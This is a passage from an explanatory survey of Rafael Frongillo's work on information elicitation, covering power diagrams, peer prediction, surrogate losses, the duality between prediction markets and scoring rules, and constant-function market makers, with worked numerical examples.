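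The proof is to multiply out the square, which gives |p|² − 2p·t + |t|² − w. Since |t|² is the same for every cell, t belongs to the cell with the largest value of 2p·t − |p|² + w. For a fixed cell, this value is affine in t, as the payoff from a fixed report must be. Paying that amount therefore makes each cell the level set of its report. Conversely, any payoff of the form x·t + c corresponds to a site at x/2 with weight |x|²/4 + c.

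Frongillo uses the theorem to test auction rules. Suppose a buyer values item a at t_a, item b at t_b, and the pair at t_a + t_b. The table shows two ways to decide what the buyer gets.

| Buyer's values | Separate sale | b only with a |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| t_a below 2, t_b at least 2 | b | Nothing |
| t_a at least 2, t_b below 2 | a | a |
| Both at least 2 | a and b | a and b |

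The separate sale passes the test because its four regions are the cells of a power diagram with sites at (1,1), (1,3), (3,1) and (3,3). The weights are equal, since the boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring sites. (The dissertation prints unequal weights, which would move the boundaries away from 2.) Charging 2 for each item makes this rule truthful.

The "b only with a" rule fails. On the line t_a = 2, the buyer must be indifferent between nothing and a where t_b is below 2, and between nothing and the pair where t_b is above 2. Because payoffs are affine, both indifferences extend along the whole line. The payoffs from a and from the pair are therefore equal everywhere on t_a = 2, so the boundary between their regions must lie on that line. But the rule puts it at t_b = 2. No single price for the pair works either. A buyer with t_a = 2 and t_b = 5 would be indifferent between nothing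 and the pair only if the pair cost 7, but if t_b were 8, it would have to cost 10.

Researchers already knew that the regions of a truthful mechanism must have flat sides. The "b only with a" rule meets that condition but fails the power diagram test, so the test is stronger. Passing the test is still only a necessary condition, because the test depends only on the shapes of the regions, not on what the buyer gets in each. Suppose the separate sale gave the pair to buyers who value only a highly, and a alone to buyers who value both highly. The regions would be the same, but no prices would make the rule truthful.

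An algorithm by Rybnikov runs the test in polynomial time. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017), which Frongillo co-wrote, uses a linear program instead.

### Reports that nobody can check

Power diagrams also led Frongillo to peer prediction, in which a participant's pay depends on how their report compares with someone else's. *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) studies the "minimal" version, where participants report only what they observed and not what they think others will say. One example is a health survey that asks whether people have ever used illegal drugs.

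The simplest scheme, Output Agreement, pays $1 if two participants give the same answer. Suppose drug users believe that 40% of participants have used drugs, and non-users believe that 20% have. If everyone else is honest, a user has a 40% chance of a match by saying "yes" and a 60% chance by saying "no", so users will lie.

In effect, the other participant's answer takes the place of the weather. The expected payment for each answer is linear in the participant's belief about what the other will answer, so the scheme elicits a finite property of that belief. Output Agreement, for example, elicits the mode. Frongillo and Witkowski show that the sets of beliefs for which each answer is best form the cells of a power diagram, and that every power diagram of this kind comes from some payment scheme. Honesty is optimal if whatever a participant observes gives them a belief in the cell for the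 matching answer.

In the survey, the boundary between the two cells is at 50%, but it needs to be between 20% and 40%. A scheme by Jurca and Faltings can move it to 30% by paying 1/0.3, or about $3.33, for matching on "yes" and 1/0.7, or about $1.43, for matching on "no". A user then expects $1.33 from "yes" and $0.86 from "no", while a non-user expects $0.67 and $1.14. Participants' estimates can differ, as long as all users put the share above 30% and all non-users put it below.

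The geometry also limits the designer's choice of payments. If the cells cover all possible beliefs and meet at a single belief that gives every answer a positive probability, the designer can change the scheme only by multiplying the payments by a positive constant and adding an amount that depends on the other participant's report. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) extends the characterisation to schemes that use reports on several tasks.

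The survey scheme works because the designer can put the boundary in the gap between the beliefs of users and non-users. People often observe something more finely graded, such as the quality of an essay, and then have to report "high" or "low". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this can undermine the incentives. In its main example, each grader's impression is the essay's quality plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The designer tells graders to report "high" for any impression above 0.1 and pays them by Output Agreement.

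If graders learned only which side of 0.1 their impression fell on, honesty would be optimal, since a grader on the high side would think another grader had a 64% chance of being there too. But a grader who sees an impression of 0.11 knows that it is partly error and expects another grader's impression to be about 0.055. The chance that the other impression exceeds 0.1 is just under one half, so "low" is the better report. Once graders near the threshold switch, the effective threshold rises, and those just above the new one have the same reason to switch, until everyone reports "low". A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it starts the same drift.

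When impressions are continuous, there is no gap between beliefs, so a grader exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two reports. Few thresholds meet this condition. Frongillo and colleagues found that more elaborate schemes often have a stable threshold, but in many cases only one, and the distribution of impressions determines where it is. As a remedy, they propose asking graders for "low", "medium" or "high" and then converting the answers to two grades. In the normal example, this gives the designer more stable thresholds to choose from.

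### Losses for machine learning

A program that learns to classify also reports a finite property. If its loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, its best prediction is the most likely label. This loss is hard to minimise directly, so programmers usually minimise a convex "surrogate" loss over real numbers and convert the result to a label. The conversion can work only if each level set of the surrogate's property lies inside a level set of the original property.

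The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is an example. With labels of 1 and −1, a prediction r has loss max(0, 1 − ry) when the true label is y. The expected loss is lowest at r = 1 if label 1 is more likely and at r = −1 if label −1 is more likely, so the sign of the best prediction gives the more likely label. At those two points, the hinge loss is twice the original loss, with 0 for a correct label and 2 for a wrong one.

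*An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2019), which Frongillo co-wrote, generalises this construction. The designer assigns each possible prediction a point in space, then builds a convex function out of flat pieces that equals the original loss at those points. Every surrogate of this shape corresponds to some discrete loss, and its minimiser can always be converted into an optimal prediction for that loss. A longer version, *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022), applies the method to surrogates for "top-k" classification, in which a program names k labels and succeeds if the true one is among them. Some of the surrogates researchers had proposed for this task are inconsistent, meaning that a program could minimise them perfectly and still choose the wrong labels.

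## Prediction markets as scoring rules in another form

A trader in an automated prediction market orders contracts without having to state a probability, and a program called a market maker calculates the charge. In Chapter 4 of the dissertation, Frongillo shows that placing an order amounts to choosing a tangent to a convex function, as reporting a forecast does. The trader specifies the tangent by its slope, rather than by the point where it touches the function's graph, as a forecaster does.

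### From quantities to prices

The market maker that Chen and Pennock described uses a convex cost function C. After selling q contracts, it charges C(q + r) − C(q) for r more, so splitting an order into parts doesn't change the total. The slope of C at q is the price per contract for a very small purchase, and because C is convex, buying never lowers that price.

Suppose an LMSR market sells a contract that pays $1 if it rains. Its cost function is C(q) = b ln(1 + e^(q/b)), where q is the number of contracts sold and b sets the liquidity, or how large an order it takes to move the price. With b = 10 and nothing sold, the price is 50 cents. It reaches 60 cents when q = 10 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 4.05 contracts. Those contracts cost $2.23, so the buyer makes $1.82 if it rains and loses $2.23 if it doesn't.

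Suppose the sponsor instead runs Hanson's shared scoring rule, using a logarithmic score multiplied by 10. Someone who changes the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 10 ln(0.6/0.5) = $1.82 if it rains and loses 10 ln(0.5/0.4) = $2.23 if it stays dry, the same payoffs as the trade in the prediction market.

The reason is that C is the convex conjugate of the score's truthful-payoff function, G(p) = 10[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. The conjugate of G is defined as

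C(q) = the maximum over p of qp − G(p).

The tangent to G with slope q therefore has height qp − C(q) at belief p. In a market, this height is the expected value of q contracts, each worth p on average, minus a charge of C(q). The slope of G at 0.6 is 4.05, the quantity that brings the price to 0.6, and the slope of C at 4.05 is 0.6. Conjugation thus converts between the price an agent reports under a scoring rule and the quantity an agent chooses in a market.

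The incentives carry over too. A trader who believes that rain is 60% likely expects to make 20 cents by buying until the price reaches 0.6. Buying on to 0.7 turns this into an expected loss of 2 cents. The sponsor's cost here can never exceed 10 ln 2, or $6.93. (The dissertation prints the formula for this cost with its sign reversed.)

Any score of this kind can run as a market, since each report has a slope, but the reverse can fail if G has a kink. For example, suppose a contract pays the change in tomorrow's temperature, in dollars, and G(r) = |r| + r²/2. The conjugate is zero for every q from −1 to 1, so a trader can buy or sell up to one contract for nothing while the price stays at zero. A trader who expects no change on average is indifferent among these bets, but the bets pay different amounts once the temperature is known. The scoring rule has only one schedule of payments for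 a report of zero, so it lacks infinitely many payoffs that the market offers. Frongillo proves that the two forms offer the same payoffs, away from the edges of the price range, if G has no kinks there and meets a mild continuity condition.

### Scoring a forecast of an average

Selling one contract per outcome becomes impractical as the number of outcomes grows. A tournament of ten teams can end in more than 3.6 million rankings. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan proposed selling only 45 contracts, one for each pair of teams, each of which pays $1 if the first team finishes above the second. Economists call such a market incomplete because traders can't bet on every outcome separately. Its prices reflect averages of the contracts' payoffs, so the matching scoring rule must score reports of those averages instead of a full distribution.

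Theorem 4.1 gives the form of every such rule. Let φ(o) be the measured quantity when the outcome is o, and let r be the forecast of its average. The payment is

G(r) + dG_r(φ(o) − r) + ℓ(o),

which is the height of the tangent at r, measured at the observed value, plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. If φ is rainfall x and G(r) = r², the first two terms come to x² − (x − r)². Setting ℓ to −x² leaves Marguerite's squared error, up to scale. Savage had found this form in 1971, but nearly all later versions assumed that the functions were smooth. Some also assumed that the client observes only φ(o) and not the outcome behind it. Frongillo needs neither assumption.

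The theorem does not cover reports on the boundary of the range. One of Frongillo's examples, which can be read as a forecast of the chance of rain, shows why. Any positive report r earns 2r − r² if it rains and −r² if it doesn't, while a report of zero earns −1 if the rain is heavy and 0 otherwise. Honesty is still optimal, because someone who believes there is no chance of rain expects no penalty for heavy rain. But that penalty applies only to a report of zero, so it can't be part of ℓ, which is the same for every report.

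### Divergences and exponential families

Frongillo connects scoring rules and markets to two further objects from statistics and machine learning. A Bregman divergence is the gap at x between a convex curve and its tangent at r:

D(x, r) = G(x) − G(r) − dG_r(x − r).

For G(x) = x², this is the squared distance (x − r)². For the logarithmic score, it is relative entropy (KL), which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. A trader who moves the price from r to their belief p expects a profit of D(p, r), which is where the 20 cents came from. A sponsor who cares about a particular kind of error can therefore choose the G whose divergence measures it.

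An exponential family is a set of distributions in which the probability of outcome o is proportional to a fixed base measure times e^(θφ(o)), where φ assigns a number to each outcome and θ varies between members. With a uniform base, each member has the greatest entropy (is the least committal) among distributions with the same average of φ. Suppose that 0, 1 or 2 inches of rain may fall, and φ is the number of inches. The member with an average of 0.5 gives the three amounts probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

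Selling θ contracts that pay $1 per inch is the same as selling 0, θ and 2θ contracts that pay $1 if the amount is 0, 1 and 2 inches, respectively. If an LMSR market maker sells only such bundles, its prices for the three amounts always belong to the exponential family. More generally, an incomplete market created by selling only certain bundles of a complete market's contracts behaves like the complete market with restricted prices.

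Grünwald and Dawid generalized exponential families in 2004 by replacing Shannon's entropy with other measures. If the measure is the sum of squared probabilities, for example, the least committal distribution with an average of 0.5 inches is 58.3%, 33.3% and 8.3%. The generalization matters because the LMSR can't produce some markets for an average, such as those whose G is quadratic.

The table shows the four objects in the market on rain with b = 10.

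| Object | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Forecast p | 10 ln p if it rains, 10 ln(1 − p) if not |
| Market | Quantity q | q − C(q) if it rains, −C(q) if not |
| Bregman divergence | Belief p and price r | 10 × KL(p; r), the expected profit of moving the price to p |
| Exponential family | Quantity q | Probability of rain e^(q/10)/(1 + e^(q/10)) |

The link between scoring rules and divergences needs the fewest assumptions. The links to markets require that G have no kinks, and the links to exponential families require further conditions, including that a least committal distribution exists for each average. Different exponential families can share the same C, so each divergence corresponds to a group of families rather than a single one.

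One practical use is turning a scoring rule for full distributions into one for a single number. Suppose there are three outcomes and the client wants only the probability r of the first. If the client assigns the remaining 1 − r to the second outcome and applies the Brier score, a forecaster whose beliefs are 50%, 10% and 40% does best by reporting 70%. The generalized exponential family instead splits the remainder equally between the other two outcomes, which makes 50% the best report. Frongillo shows that any scoring rule for an average can arise in this way from some entropy. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the designer can build a suitable entropy out of G itself, and there is no simple general test of which scores come from a given familiar entropy.

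### Matching the payments to the sponsor's stake

The firm that runs a market to help it store m characters at $1 per bit chooses G to suit that purpose. If the true character frequencies are p\* and the firm designs its code for an estimate p_T, each character takes H(p\*) + KL(p\*; p_T) bits on average. The entropy H(p\*) is the lowest average any code could achieve, and KL(p\*; p_T) is the average number of extra bits caused by the error in the estimate.

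An LMSR market that starts at p_0 and ends at p_T pays traders α[KL(p\*; p_0) − KL(p\*; p_T)] on average, where α scales the payouts. Adding the two costs gives

total cost = mH(p\*) + (m − α)KL(p\*; p_T) + αKL(p\*; p_0).

Only the middle term depends on the final estimate, which is why the firm gains from a better one whenever α is below m.

Suppose a million characters come from a four-letter alphabet with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the firm starts out assuming all four letters are equally common. In the table, α is half of m.

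| Final estimate | Storage | Paid to traders | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Correct | $1,750,000 | $125,000 | $1,875,000 |
| In reverse order | $2,625,000 | −$312,500 | $2,312,500 |

The firm and the traders split savings and losses equally. With an α between 0 and 1, as the dissertation recommends, the traders would get at most 25 cents in total for finding the true frequencies, and the firm would recover at most 63 cents of the $625,000 loss from a reversed estimate. An α that is a sizeable fraction of m fits the argument much better.

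### What the price measures when traders disagree

Each trader in these examples has a reason to move the price to match their own belief, but real traders have limited money and different opinions. In the last chapter, Frongillo models a market in which traders arrive one at a time, drawn at random from a fixed population, and asks how to interpret the resulting prices.

A market's stationary price is the price at which the expected change from the next trade is zero. Its equilibrium price, in the textbook sense, is the price at which purchases and sales would balance if everyone traded at one fixed price. Theorem 6.1 shows that the stationary price approaches the equilibrium price as liquidity grows, under technical conditions on how traders respond to prices. Frongillo left open whether traders who maximize expected utility always meet those conditions.

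The market may still seldom trade near either price. Kelly bettors maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. At a fixed price π, a Kelly bettor with wealth W and belief p buys W(p − π)/[π(1 − π)] contracts. A bettor with $1 and a belief of 0.6 therefore buys 0.4 contracts at a price of 0.5. That order moves the price to 0.51 in an LMSR market with b = 10, but to almost 0.60 with b = 1, so in the second market the latest price mostly reflects the latest trader's belief.

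Theorem 6.3 identifies this process with stochastic mirror descent, a machine learning method for minimizing an average of many functions. At each step, the algorithm picks one function at random and moves to reduce it, using a Bregman divergence to keep the move small. Here each trader supplies a function and each trade is a step. For Kelly bettors whose beliefs are unrelated to their wealth, the average function is lowest at the traders' mean belief. Known results guarantee that the average of the points reached comes close to the minimum, but the last point may not. This suggests using the average of past prices instead of the current price, or raising the liquidity in proportion to the square root of the number of trades.

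Frongillo tested the first idea with a Princeton survey that asked people to estimate a candidate's chance of winning each of the 50 states in a US election. For each state, he simulated Kelly bettors who each had $1 and a belief drawn from the survey answers. He did 20 runs of 100 trades at each of nine liquidity levels, from b = 1 to b = 50.

The average price tracked the mean belief much better than the current price did when beliefs were spread out and liquidity was low. In one state with spread-out beliefs and a mean of 0.26, the average was far more reliable at b = 1, but at b = 10 the current price was closer early in trading. In a state where most people agreed and the mean was 0.9, averaging had a much smaller advantage, and across the states with concentrated beliefs the current price did better. This is probably because every run began at 0.5 and the average includes those early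 prices.

The beliefs were real, but the trades were simulated, and the simulated bettors chose their orders as if the price would stay fixed during the purchase. At b = 1, a bettor who believes 0.9 and finds a price of 0.2 orders 4.4 contracts, which pushes the price to 0.95, past the bettor's own belief. A trader facing an actual cost function would see the price rise and stop sooner. Some of the noise that averaging removes may therefore come from how the model sets order sizes.

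The mean belief can also differ from the truth. In another of Frongillo's simulations, a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each trader sees six flips and combines them with a mild prior belief that the coin is fair. The traders' mean belief is 58.6%, and the average price settles near it. Together, the 2,000 traders see 12,000 flips, enough to estimate the coin's bias to within about one percentage point if they pooled their evidence. But they don't learn from the price, so the market averages their conclusions instead.

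### Convergence when traders return

Frongillo and Reid's *Convergence Analysis of Prediction Markets via Randomized Subspace Descent* (2015) answers questions from two other papers about whether such markets converge and how fast. In their model, the same traders return repeatedly in random order. Each trader accounts for how an order affects its price and picks the order that most reduces a measure of their own risk. The market maker's risk stays constant, so each trade lowers the total risk in the market.

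They proved that the total comes within ε of its minimum after a number of trades proportional to 1/ε. If the cost function is smooth enough, the number of trades grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so each tenfold gain in accuracy takes about the same number of extra trades. The result also covers networks in which groups of people trade directly, without a central market maker.

The price still settles on a compromise. For traders with exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, it is a weighted average of the traders' beliefs and the market's starting point, with more weight on traders who tolerate more risk. For a yes-or-no event, the averaging applies to the logarithm of the odds. If a market starts at 50% and its only trader believes 90% and has three times the market maker's risk tolerance, the price settles at about 84%. According to a published review of the paper,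 Frongillo and Reid replied that whether the model of behaviour is reasonable "is really an economics question". Yu, Gao and colleagues continued the study of convergence in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) and proposed a mechanism based on multivariate utility that unifies several existing market makers.

### Combining experts with other entropies

At the end of the fourth chapter, Frongillo conjectured that generalized exponential families might lead to new versions of Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which combines predictions from several experts. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), which is Bayesian updating when the loss is logarithmic and η is 1. For losses that Vovk called mixable, the algorithm's total loss never exceeds the best expert's by more than a constant, however many rounds there are. With logarithmic loss and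 100 experts, the constant is ln 100, or about 4.6.

*Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (Reid, Williamson and colleagues, 2014), which Frongillo co-wrote, confirmed that versions of Vovk's algorithm exist for other entropies. The proof relies on the fact that adding one to every entry of the input raises the entropy's conjugate by exactly one. Every market cost function for a complete set of outcomes has the same property, which means that one contract on each outcome costs $1 in total. The logarithms and exponentials in Vovk's algorithm are one way to obtain this property.

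The new versions have not clearly improved on the old one. No useful loss works with the quadratic entropy. In numerical tests with two experts and two outcomes, Shannon's entropy gave the lowest bound for all four losses. For logarithmic loss, its bound was 0.69, while the bounds for the alternatives ranged from 0.74 to 6.92. Reid and colleagues conjectured that Shannon's entropy is always best. *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018) studied generalized mixability further.

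### Exchanges that hold no forecasts

The duality also applies to markets that were not designed to collect opinions. Uniswap, an automated exchange for digital assets, holds reserves of two assets and accepts any trade that keeps the product of the reserves constant. If it holds 10 units of each, a trader who takes 2 units of the first must put in 2.5 of the second, since 8 × 12.5 = 100. An exchange that keeps some function of its reserves constant is called a constant-function market maker (CFMM).

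*An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2023) shows how to convert these exchanges into prediction markets and back. For example, the two assets can be a "rain" contract, which pays $1 if it rains, and a "no rain" contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't. One of each is always worth $1, so pairs can replace cash. A trader with $2.50 can turn it into 2.5 pairs and swap the 2.5 "no rain" contracts for 2 more "rain" contracts. The trader has then bought 4.5 "rain" contracts for $2.50, and the price of a "rain" contract has risen from 50 to 61 cents.

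The resulting cost function is convex, so Uniswap has a proper scoring rule. With these reserves, a forecast of p earns −10√((1 − p)/p) if it rains and −10√(p/(1 − p)) if not. Near even odds, the market closely resembles the LMSR with b = 10. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 4.08 contracts and costs $2.25, compared with 4.05 contracts and $2.23 under the LMSR. The two differ greatly at extreme prices, and moving from 0.5 to 0.99 costs $89.50 under Uniswap's rule but $39.12 under the LMSR. The sponsor can lose up to $10 under Uniswap's rule, compared with $6.93 under the LMSR.

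Chen and Pennock had derived the same cost function in 2007 for a market maker with logarithmic utility, and the companies Gnosis and Manifold had already applied Uniswap's rule to contracts on events. Frongillo and colleagues add a general reason why such conversions work. They start from four requirements for a good exchange:

- it never offers a trade that is plainly worse than another on offer;
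- splitting a trade brings no advantage;
- traders can always exchange any bundle for some amount of any other;
- repeating a purchase never gets a better rate.

For given starting reserves, an exchange meets all four conditions if and only if it is a constant-function market maker (CFMM) whose function is increasing and concave. Each such CFMM can be converted into a prediction market with a proper scoring rule.

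The basic conversion leaves out fees and loans, and it can produce an exchange that runs out of an asset. Frongillo and colleagues fix the second problem by adjusting prices to the size of the reserves. The scoring rule applies only when the assets are contracts on an event that someone will eventually observe. If they are two ordinary currencies, the same formula still sets an exchange rate, but there is no outcome to score it against.
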